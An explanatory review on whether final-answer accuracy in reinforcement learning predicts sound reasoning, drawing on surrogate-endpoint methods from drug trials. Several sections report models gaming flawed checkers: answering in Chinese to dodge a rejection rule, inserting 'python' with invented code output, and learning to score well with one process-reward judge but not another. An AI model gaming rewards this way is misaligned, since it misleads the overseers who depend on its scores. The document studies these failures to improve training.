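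Chen and colleagues chose these questions because the model did not improve on them, which partly explains the poor reasoning. Overall accuracy was not misleading here, since it and the quality of the reasoning both stayed low. The occasional correct answer was misleading, however, because it earned a full reward even though the reasoning behind it was often worthless.

Longer training may be riskier. Chen and colleagues mention that accuracy on some unlearnable questions eventually rose sharply while performance on new problems fell. The model may have been memorising the answers, in which case the rise in accuracy came from β.

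### Checkers that accept wrong answers

In the experiments so far, the checker marked final answers accurately. When a checker makes mistakes, its mark is only a surrogate for a correct answer. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much harm such mistakes do in programming, where a checker usually runs a few tests and accepts any program that passes them. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the design and analysis before collecting the data.

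Both arms of the experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 Python problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. One arm used the original tests, about three per problem, while the other used about 105 stricter tests per problem. Zhang then gave the models from both arms 292 new problems and scored their solutions with strict tests.

The model trained with the strict tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the new problems than the model trained with the original tests. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, well within the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance for an acceptable loss. The original tests did distort the reward, since the model scored 8.37 points higher on them during training than on the strict tests.

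This null result is only partly reassuring, because training raised accuracy only slightly in both arms, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new problems from the same collection and by less than 2 points on problems from a different one. The largest loss within the confidence interval would be about a third of the total gain.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the strict ones, and found that 47.57% had real bugs. Most of the others failed for different reasons, such as strict tests that rejected working code or used inputs the problem did not allow. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 36.4% to 60.5%. In two other model families, the share with real bugs was 45.37% and 62.78%.

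The leaky tests rewarded many buggy programs. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed these tests, every program failed the strict tests, so training encouraged only buggy programs in those groups. But the share of such programs stayed flat over 400 training steps, and an 800-step follow-up with two other models found no growth either. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. On the problem that produced the most of these bugs, all 55 buggy programs were different, so training had no single trick to reinforce.

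### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, gave models such a trick on purpose. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals for 500 steps, using checkers with different faults. Some faults were random. Others were systematic, so that a certain feature of the response always caused an error. The table gives accuracy on new problems after training:

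| Checker's fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
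| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors by the checker mostly slowed learning, though rejecting half of the right answers at random lowered OLMo3-7B's score by more than 13 points. Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more damage. Systematically rejecting right answers did little damage, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

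The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. The models learned to begin with "Certainly" and then usually did the arithmetic properly. Once nearly every response earned a reward, the models had nothing left to learn from and stopped improving. The word "python" led them to write imitation code and invent its output, so rewarding the word rewarded bad arithmetic. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, one response gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

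Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation with 51 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they measured how common it was before training and whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than average. They then trained a model with a checker that accepted any response containing the phrase. Common phrases associated with less accurate responses led to collapse, while phrases associated with more accurate ones led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with less accurate responses did little harm, because the model stopped using them before it could benefit from them.

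The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. Youden's index, which determines the direction of learning when errors are random, is also a poor predictor if a developer measures it only before training.

Using a perfect checker every tenth step largely rescued the runs that had levelled off. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", the researchers had to use it every second step.

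Zhang's checker also made systematic errors, so such errors alone don't explain the contrast with Egashira and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat what triggers the error. The word "Certainly" triggers the error on every problem, but a model can't reuse a gap in one Python problem's tests on the next problem.

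The same distinction should apply to correct answers with bad steps, which are false positives if the goal is sound reasoning. Lucky errors scattered over many questions are like Zhang's buggy programs, and training may not make them more common. A shortcut that works on most questions is more like a trigger word. In an example Gupta and Joshi describe, models had to infer a rule from labelled cases, but the checker tested only whether the output gave the right labels. After training, one model listed the labels one by one, without finding a rule, on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

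### Small models and short runs

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Zhang's had at most 1.5 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues' at most 3 billion, and Yu and colleagues' at most 7 billion. Larger models start with sounder reasoning, which made training more beneficial in Lu and colleagues' experiment. They may also be better at finding flaws in a checker. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model and saw the same delays, plateaus and collapse, so a moderate increase in size did not prevent the damage.

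Short runs are more likely to miss harm than benefit. Sound reasoning can spread early while a shortcut is still rare, as in the earlier example with three kinds of chain. The shortcut may take over only later. In the rule-finding tasks, true performance stopped improving after about 250 steps while the reward kept rising. Zhang's 800-step follow-up is useful evidence against slow growth for one of its two models, but for the other it had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

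The choice of model family is another limitation. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of those studies, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model had probably seen many of the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Rising accuracy in such a model is weak evidence that the rewards taught it anything, so Wen and colleagues' results on the newer AIME 2025 problems are stronger evidence than their results on older ones.

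## Comparing many training runs, as drug trials are pooled

None of these experiments shows how well a gain in accuracy predicts a gain in soundness under an untried reward. One training run cannot show this, just as one drug trial cannot show that a relative effect will hold in the next. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, compares predicting from one trial to drawing a regression line from the origin through a single point. In 2000 he, Buyse and three other statisticians proposed using many trials instead.

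### Association among patients and among trials

Each trial in their method measures both S and T, which gives the treatment's effect on each. Each trial is a point on a graph of one effect against the other. Trial-level association is how well the effects on S predict the effects on T. The usual measure is the trial-level R², which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in effects on T that the effects on S explain.

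Individual-level association measures whether patients with better values of S also have better values of T, after allowing for each patient's trial and treatment group.

Each training run corresponds to a trial, and each response to a patient. Audits of correct answers measure individual-level association, because they compare the soundness of right and wrong responses. Trial-level association is strong when the runs that raise accuracy most also raise soundness most.

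Individual-level and trial-level associations can differ greatly, as they did in breast cancer. Some patients who take drugs before surgery have a pathological complete response, meaning that no invasive cancer remains in the tissue the surgeon removes. Buyse and colleagues discuss a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had relapses, deaths and similar events at 0.44 times the rate of the others, a strong individual-level association. But the trial-level R² was only 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so how much a treatment raised the rate of complete responses barely predicted how much it delayed relapse or death.

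Confounding by the severity of the cancer may explain the discrepancy. Doctors may also give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, which would narrow the difference between the groups. Critics objected that the analysis included only 12 trials and that these compared very different treatments. Buyse and colleagues accept the analysis's limitations but reject the critics' alternative of relying on the individual-level association.

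Even a high trial-level R² leaves considerable uncertainty about the next trial. Molenberghs shows that even with unlimited data, the variance of the prediction error would be 1 − R² times the variance of the effects on T. With an R² of 0.85, the typical error is therefore 39% as large as it would be without the surrogate. So Hughes and colleagues recommend reporting a prediction interval, the likely range of results in a new trial, as well as a confidence interval for the average.

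Researchers can turn this uncertainty into a practical rule by calculating the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on S that predicts a significant effect on T. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* gives an example from advanced prostate cancer, with progression-free survival judged by scans as the surrogate. Ten trials gave an R² of 0.78 and a threshold hazard ratio of 0.83. A drug therefore had to cut the rate of progression or death by at least 17% before researchers could predict longer overall survival.

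There is no agreed R² at which a surrogate becomes valid. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* reports that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower confidence limit of the trial-level correlation is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper limit is at most 0.70. Researchers are often less strict. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviews 47 studies that declared this surrogate valid and finds that 15 gave no quantitative argument.

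A strong relationship can also weaken as treatments change. Buyse and colleagues report that progression-free survival had a trial-level R² of 0.98 in ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, run when patients whose cancer progressed had few other drugs to try. In a later set of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46.

### Prentice's condition and trial-level association are independent

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. Before a company changes such a product, it can run the old and new versions on a set of test tasks and have a judge, often another language model, score the results. It can also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one version and measures what they do. Schultzberg asks when a company can rely on the judge's scores alone, since they are quicker to get. Each change to the product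 is a trial, the difference in the judge's scores is the effect on S, and the difference in user behavior in the A/B test is the effect on T.

He proves that Prentice's condition, under which T does not depend on treatment once S is known, neither implies trial-level association nor follows from it. For the first half of the proof, he constructs four equally likely changes:

| Effect on S | Gain in T per unit of S | Effect on T |
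|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each change, treatment affects T only through S, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. But a change that raises S by 2 is no more likely to help than one that raises it by 1, and both have a 50% chance of doing harm.

For the other half, he supposes that each change raises S and T by the same amount, and that each user's S and T vary randomly and independently of each other. A change's effect on S then predicts its effect on T perfectly. But among users with the same S, treated users still have a higher T on average, so Prentice's condition fails.

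PSA may be a similar case. According to *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy*, the time until PSA rises again after prostate cancer treatment met Prentice's criteria in one trial, but two meta-analyses found that a related PSA endpoint was not a valid surrogate for survival.

The second half of the proof resembles the case of final answers. If α and β never change, changes in accuracy are always proportional to changes in soundness, so the trial-level R² is 1 even though Prentice's condition fails. Trial-level association is therefore a suitable test for a marker that comes after the outcome, and it can still hold when α and β vary somewhat.

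How much variation it can tolerate depends on how much soundness itself varies. Suppose that α − β starts at 0.7, α stays fixed, and about half of the responses are unsound after training. Across many rewards, soundness rises by 5 points on average with a standard deviation of 10, while β has an average change of zero and varies independently. If the changes follow normal distributions, the accuracy identity gives roughly these results:

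| Standard deviation of the change in β | Trial-level R² | Accuracy gain needed for 95% confidence that soundness rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 | Any gain |
| 10 points | 0.66 | 8 points |
| 20 points | 0.33 | 22 points |

The last column is a version of the surrogate threshold effect. If β tends to rise most in the runs where soundness falls, for example because a shortcut replaces sound reasoning, accuracy predicts soundness less well than the table indicates.

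### Noise and biased judges

Random error makes a trial-level association look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's running example, the true effects on test scores have a variance of 4 and the sampling error has a variance of 1, so 4/5 of the observed variation is real. In the A/B tests, only half of it is real. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed value will tend towards

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

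Noisy measurements could lead a company to discard a useful surrogate. The company can correct for this by estimating the variance from sampling error and subtracting it. Schultzberg simulated sets of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements. Uncorrected estimates of R² averaged 0.13 and corrected ones averaged 0.53, although a typical corrected estimate was still off by 0.17.

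The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If accuracy and soundness are measured on the same few hundred responses, a lucky sample can raise both, which makes the association look too strong. With a true R² of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the corrected estimate averaged 0.98.

A biased judge causes a different problem. Suppose that a change raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, and that the judge passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. If these rates hold for both versions, the measured pass rate rises by 1.7 points. All effects shrink in the same proportion, so the trial-level R² does not change. But suppose the judge passes only 87% of good replies from the new version, perhaps because of their style. The pass rate then falls from 58.55% to 58.30%, even though the new version is better. Testing on more tasks would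 only make the company more certain of the wrong conclusion. Schultzberg recommends having people label samples from both versions to check whether the judge's error rates differ.

Training on answers often changes how a model writes, so a judge of soundness could easily have different error rates before and after training. Judges also accept unsound reasoning more often when the final answer is right, which could create a false association between accuracy and soundness. Suppose true soundness stays at 40% while β, the share of unsound reasoning that reaches a correct answer, rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose also that the judge accepts all sound reasoning, 30% of unsound reasoning with a correct answer and 5% of unsound reasoning with a wrong one. Measured soundness would then rise from 46% to 52%. Across many runs, it would rise most where shortcuts had become most successful.

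### Which runs belong together

Pooling different kinds of change can make a useless surrogate look good. Schultzberg gives an example with two kinds, such as small edits to instructions and replacements of the whole model. Within each kind, the effect on S is unrelated to the effect on T, so R² is zero. But one kind tends to produce large gains on both and the other losses on both, so the pooled R² is 0.81. Pooling short training runs of weak models with long runs of strong ones could give a similar result.

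*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models, which are networks that score responses. Reward models that did not match the model being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompt, did well on the benchmark and at choosing the best of several responses, but lagged behind when researchers used them to train a model. A good benchmark score was therefore a weaker sign of success in training for these reward models than for well-matched ones.

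Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on 183 headline changes from the archive of Upworthy, a US media site that had tested alternative headlines on its readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the true endpoint was the share of readers who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the R² was only 0.023 even after correction for noise. The ratings would have had to improve by 134 points on a 100-point scale before the company could adopt a headline without an A/B test, so under the rule, all 183 changes needed one.

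This result shows that precise measurement cannot make up for measuring the wrong thing. It does not show that model judges are generally poor surrogates, because clarity and clicks are different goals, and a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. Schultzberg also looked at ten kinds of headline change separately, but 9 to 27 examples of each were too few to establish a relationship or rule one out.

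A company that starts to trust its test scores stops collecting the evidence that would show when they have stopped working. Schultzberg simulated a product team for which the changes with the largest gains in test scores began to harm users. The team had accepted a 10% risk that a change it adopted would bring no benefit, but the actual share rose to 31%. The team still ran A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but monitoring those tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. When the team also tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted on scores alone, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations.

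### Forty tasks as forty trials

The closest study to a pooled analysis of training on answers is by Yu and colleagues, who trained the same models separately on 40 puzzle tasks. Treating each task as a trial lets us test whether tasks with larger gains in accuracy also had larger gains in the study's two measures of reasoning, sufficiency and causal importance. For the 3-billion-parameter model, gains in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.57 with gains in sufficiency (p = 0.0001), but only 0.17 with gains in causal importance (p = 0.31).

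With 40 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.3 to 0.75 for sufficiency and from about −0.15 to 0.46 for causal importance. By the German institute's standard, accuracy would be an uncertain surrogate for sufficiency and an invalid one for causal importance. That standard was not designed for rank correlations, and noise may have weakened both correlations. Disagreement between judges probably added little noise for sufficiency, because a second model's measurements of the changes correlated at 0.97 with the first's.

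Even with a positive correlation, a typical gain in accuracy may not come with better reasoning. Sufficiency fell in 63% of the tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 points. Above 50 points, both measures reliably rose, which makes that gain a rough surrogate threshold effect, but few training runs produce gains that large. Sufficiency before training also had a correlation of 0.62 with sufficiency afterwards.

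The pattern was different in models of other sizes:

| Model | Correlation of accuracy with sufficiency | Correlation of accuracy with causal importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 3 billion | 0.57 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| 7 billion | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.22 (not significant) |

Causal importance had the stronger correlation in the smallest model and sufficiency in the middle one, but neither correlation was significant in the largest. These differences may be partly chance, but they give little reason to expect the 3-billion-parameter result to hold for another model.

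The bigger weakness is that each correlation comes from one model, and every run used the same kind of reward. The 40 tasks are therefore more like 40 hospitals testing one drug than trials of 40 drugs. Statisticians do sometimes compare hospitals within a trial. Molenberghs divided the trial of interferon for macular degeneration into its 36 centres and found an R² of 0.69 between the effects on vision at six months and at one year. Such an analysis can show whether the relationship holds from place to place, but not whether it would hold for another drug. Likewise, Yu and colleagues' results provide little evidence about what would happen under a stricter checker, a penalty for length or a different choice of questions. Also, neither of their measures tests for soundness.

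### A study of many rewards

To test whether accuracy is a good surrogate when the reward changes, researchers have to vary the reward. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, did this on a small scale. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems, rewarding correct final answers, intermediate calculations that matched a reference solution, or a mixture of the two. They measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and the validity of the reasoning on 45.

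| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% calculations, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% |

The reward that led to the highest accuracy also led to the least valid reasoning. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that rewarding only the calculations made the steps more valid than rewarding only the answers did, but these figures show the reverse. Three rewards and 45 problems are too few to estimate a trial-level association.

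A larger comparison is practical. Egashira and colleagues trained models with 51 different trigger phrases, and *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares 50 reward functions. But that paper ranks the reward functions by the models' final answers, and the top one rewarded reasoning spread over several lines, whether or not the reasoning was correct. Without a measure of soundness, nobody can tell whether that reward improved the reasoning or only its layout.

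*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) comes closest to the right design, although its true endpoint was human preference. The researchers trained nine copies of one language model by the same procedure, changing only the reward model. Members of the public cast 12,190 votes between pairs of responses without knowing which models had written them. The best benchmark measure of a reward model had a correlation of 0.77 with the trained models' popularity. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and 0.77 is probably too high because it comes from the best of many measures. The researchers stopped at nine because of the cost.

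A study would need more rewards to settle the matter for final answers. For the lower confidence limit to reach the German institute's 0.85, the observed correlation would have to be about 0.97 with nine rewards, but only about 0.91 with 50. All 50 runs could start from the same model, with rewards that differed in the strictness of the checker, the type of question, partial credit, penalties for length and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The set should include rewards that researchers expect to encourage shortcuts, because testing only safer rewards would provide little evidence about the dangerous ones. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much of the variation was due to chance.

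Graders should not know which reward was used in training, or whether a response came from before or after training. Removing the final answer would make it harder for them to excuse bad steps because the answer was right, though a grader who solved the problem could still guess whether the response was correct. A language model could do most of the grading if people also labelled a sample from every run to check for changes in the grader's error rates. Accuracy and soundness should be measured on separate sets of questions of the same type, so that errors in the two measurements are unrelated.

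The grading would be manageable. Judging 400 responses per reward gives a standard error of at most 2.5 points for soundness. If the true changes in soundness had a standard deviation of 5 points, 80% of the observed variance would be real. Fifty rewards would require 20,000 judgements after training, plus one set for the original model.

The decisive test is to predict results left out of the analysis. The prostate cancer researchers left out one trial at a time and predicted it from the others. Leaving out one reward at a time could be too easy a test, because a slightly altered copy of that reward might remain in the data. A harder test would leave out a whole family, such as every reward that used multiple-choice questions, and predict the change in soundness from accuracy alone before anyone graded the responses. If the prediction intervals contained the right proportion of the results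 and were narrow enough to exclude a fall in soundness, a developer could rely on accuracy for new rewards of that kind. If the predictions worked only within families, each new family would need its own study, much as the German institute wants surrogates validated separately for each class of drug.

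## Rewards that score the reasoning itself

A developer could try to reward sound reasoning directly instead of running dozens of experiments to find out how well answers predict it. A process reward attempts this by scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. But a person or a model has to assign that score, and training raises the score, which is still a surrogate for the true endpoint of soundness.

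Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound reasoning and 20% of unsound reasoning. If a fraction p of the model's reasoning is sound, the judge's acceptance rate is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p). This is the earlier formula for accuracy, with the judge's acceptance in place of a correct answer. If the model learns to write unsound reasoning that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the acceptance rate can rise from 48% to 70.5% while the share of sound reasoning falls from 40% to 35%.

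A process reward replaces one surrogate for sound reasoning, the correct final answer, with another, a judge's opinion of the steps. The new surrogate may be better or worse. A judge can reject a correct answer reached by luck, which an answer key cannot do. But the wording of a step can change a judge's opinion of it, while no wording can make a wrong final answer match the key.

### Labels for every step

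*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) made an early comparison between feedback on reasoning steps and feedback on final answers, using grade-school problems. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the two led to similar final performance, but feedback on steps reduced the use of incorrect reasoning to reach correct answers, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

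Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, made a larger comparison on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems, marking each step as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers trained a model based on GPT-4 to predict these labels. They scored each solution by multiplying the model's probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scored about 0.6.

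The researchers used a judge trained on reasoning steps to choose the best of many solutions to each problem, and the chosen solution had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 recent exam questions in science and mathematics, this method gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The two judges were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, fairer comparison in which the large judge replaced human labellers. They trained small judges on the same solutions with one of three kinds of label: whether the final answer was right, whether the large judge accepted the whole solution, or which steps it accepted. Whole-solution labels worked better than answer labels, probably because they did not mark lucky answers as successes. Step labels worked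 best, so marking where the mistake was also helped.

These results are about choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues measured success by the final answer, and they deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the judge's scores. A judge that chooses well in this setting may do much worse once a model has been trained on those scores.

### Training on a learned judge

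In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, using a process reward model, a network that scores each reasoning step, as the only source of reward. On a set of hard problems, the reward model's score rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. The responses had a tidy step-by-step format and overused certain stock words.

They then scored the responses with a second process reward model, which had played no part in the training. The table compares training on the judge's score alone with VeriGate, their own method:

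| Reward | Score from the training judge | Score from the other judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The model trained on the judge's score alone had learned to score well with that judge but not with the second one. The second judge is also a learned model, so its score only hints at whether the reasoning is sound. Still, a large disagreement between two judges is a warning sign that is easy to check for.

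The damage depended on model size. With 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained on the judge's score solved 14.2% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 39.8% for one trained on answers. With 7 billion parameters, the figures were 61.0% and 61.7%.

VeriGate uses the answer key when a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, and uses the judge only when every attempt is wrong. It also compares each step's score with the average for that problem, so a habit that raises every step's score by the same amount earns no extra reward. With this method, the smaller model solved 41.6% of the MATH-500 problems and the larger model solved 62.3%.

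In VeriGate, the answer key protects the model against a bad judge, but this does not solve the problem of lucky answers. A lucky answer in a mixed group still earns the full reward because the judge never reads it.

### A rubric for each problem

Mang and colleagues sorted false positives, which are correct answers reached through unsound reasoning, into six kinds. They then built a judge to penalise them through a process reward.

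First, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, listing what a sound solution must do. The criteria targeted the known faults. For example, a rubric might require the solver to check that a divisor is not zero, or to prove a general rule instead of testing a few cases. Each rubric had to allow any valid method. The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the answer key.

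Gemini then scored a varied set of solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubrics, and a much smaller 4-billion-parameter model learned to imitate its scores. The smaller model supplied the reward for 200 steps of training. A comparison model started from the same weights and trained the same way, but with a reward for correct answers.

The main measure was Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems on which at least one of 1,024 attempts had a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. On AIME 2024, the model trained on answers scored 26.7% (8 of 30 problems) and the model trained on rubrics scored 62.6% (about 19). When only the answer had to be correct, the figures were about 58% and 84%, so the rubric reward also helped the model find more correct answers.

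The kinds of fault changed too:

| Fault in solutions with correct answers | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%, but errors that did not affect the answer became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to longer, more detailed solutions, which have more chances for error. The tradeoff is good for a developer who wants a valid argument for the answer, but less so if every line must be true. Longer responses were somewhat less likely to pass Gemini's check, so length by itself did not help a response pass.

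Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has a confound. One model was trained with an answer key and the other with scores from Gemini, a far stronger model, so the gain may come from Gemini rather than the rubrics. To separate the two effects, they would have needed Gemini to score solutions without rubrics, which they judged too expensive.

Gemini also wrote the rubrics, scored the examples used to train the small judge, and decided which final solutions counted as verified. A model that had only learned to produce what Gemini rates highly would therefore do well on that measure. The human annotators' labels make this less likely, because they showed no sign that Gemini's verdicts were biased towards the rubric-trained model.

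Of the solutions that the small judge gave the top score of 10, 17.6% were false positives, compared with 98.2% of those it scored 0. The model could earn no more reward by fixing the faults in a solution that already scored 10. The judge also stayed fixed while the model changed, and 200 steps may be too few for the model to find the faults that the judge misses.

### A judge for the judge

Shao and colleagues trained a model on a reward for proofs. To supply that reward, they first trained a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's faults and gives it a score. For the verifier's training, experts scored proofs of competition problems as 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the experts' score.

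This reward doesn't check whether the faults the verifier lists are real. Suppose a proof leaves out a case near the end, and the experts give it 0.5. The verifier overlooks the missing case, objects to a correct inequality in the second line, and also gives 0.5. It earns the full reward even though the fault it reported doesn't exist. The verifier's score acts as a final answer and its list of faults as the reasoning, so a verifier rewarded only for the score can produce false positives just as a problem-solver can.

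Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade the verifier's reports. It learned to predict experts' grades, which were based on whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The verifier's old reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing a fault lowered the reward even when the score was right. The average quality of the verifier's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. But those quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it.

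The meta-verifier also learned by matching expert scores, which raises the question of who checks it. Shao and colleagues answer that each job is easier than the one before, since deciding whether a named fault exists takes less skill than finding one in a long proof. This is plausible, but it covers only the faults that the verifier reports, because the meta-verifier does not look for errors the verifier missed.

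The finished verifier supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own work. Its proof counted for 76% of the reward and its self-assessment for 24%, which made honesty pay:

| True score of the proof | Reward if the model assesses it correctly | Reward if the model calls it perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | At most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

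As the proofs improved, labelling them by hand became slow. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced the human labels with many independent runs of the verifier, using the meta-verifier to confirm the faults they reported. A proof in which no run found a real fault got a score of 1. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts. However, a flawed proof would enter the training data labelled as correct if every run missed the flaw, and this would train the next verifier to accept that flaw.

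The best evidence that this did not go badly wrong comes from human experts, who graded the system's highest-scoring proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the system's own checks, and on the other problems it usually identified the real gaps. This work shows that a reward for proofs can succeed, but Shao and colleagues did not train a matching model on final answers, so it is unclear how much the proof reward adds.

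Judges without such training are less reliable. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave six models Olympiad-level proofs that people had graded. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This corresponds to a Youden's index, the acceptance rate for correct proofs minus the rate for flawed ones, of 0.53 to 0.75.

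Either value would be enough to push training in the right direction if a judge's errors were random, but Naik and colleagues found systematic errors. Some judges repeated a proof's faulty argument and approved it, while others filled a gap with their own argument and gave the proof credit for it. A model trained on scores from the second kind of judge could learn to leave out the hard parts of a proof.

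The judge's performance also depended on its instructions. Requiring strict step-by-step grading lowered one model's balanced accuracy by about 27 points, mainly because the model rejected correct proofs. Combining 12 verdicts from varied prompts, and accepting a proof only if at least eight were favourable, raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one collection. One of the most useful prompts used the judge's habit of filling gaps to detect them, by having it repair the proof first and reject it if the repair was substantial.

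### What a reasoning score adds to the outcome

A developer who already knows whether an attempt succeeded and how much it cost may learn little more from a score for the reasoning. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a score adds. They asked AI agents to write software tests to expose a known bug. The visible outcome was whether the test ran and failed on the faulty code, as it should.

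Neither the agents nor the judges could see the true endpoint, which was whether a test was good. A good test had to fail on the faulty code, pass once the real fix was in place, give the same result when repeated, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 of 1,255 attempts met this standard. Of the 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty code, 71% did not meet it, so the visible outcome left many bad tests for a judge to identify.

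Five Qwen3 judges read the full record of each attempt and scored the quality of the work. The table gives each judge's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random good attempt above a random bad one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows how much the AUC of a prediction based on outcome and cost rises from 0.826 when the judge's score is added.

| Judge | AUC alone | Added to outcome and cost |
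|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.642 | 0.014 |
| 8 billion | 0.676 | 0.020 |
| 14 billion | 0.665 | 0.023 |
| 14 billion, reasoning before it scores | 0.700 | 0.018 |
| 32 billion | 0.728 | 0.050 |

Only the largest judge added an amount clearly above zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 0.081. Its contribution fell to 0.020 when Yan and colleagues added eight simple counts to the prediction, such as how many files the agent had read and how often it had run its test, so these counts could partly replace the judge.

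The judge helped most when the outcome was least informative. The largest judge added 0.110 for the weakest agent, whose visible results were a poor guide to its hidden ones, and 0.012 for the strongest. By the same logic, a process reward should be most useful on questions whose answers are easy to guess and least useful on those where unsound reasoning nearly always leads to a wrong answer.

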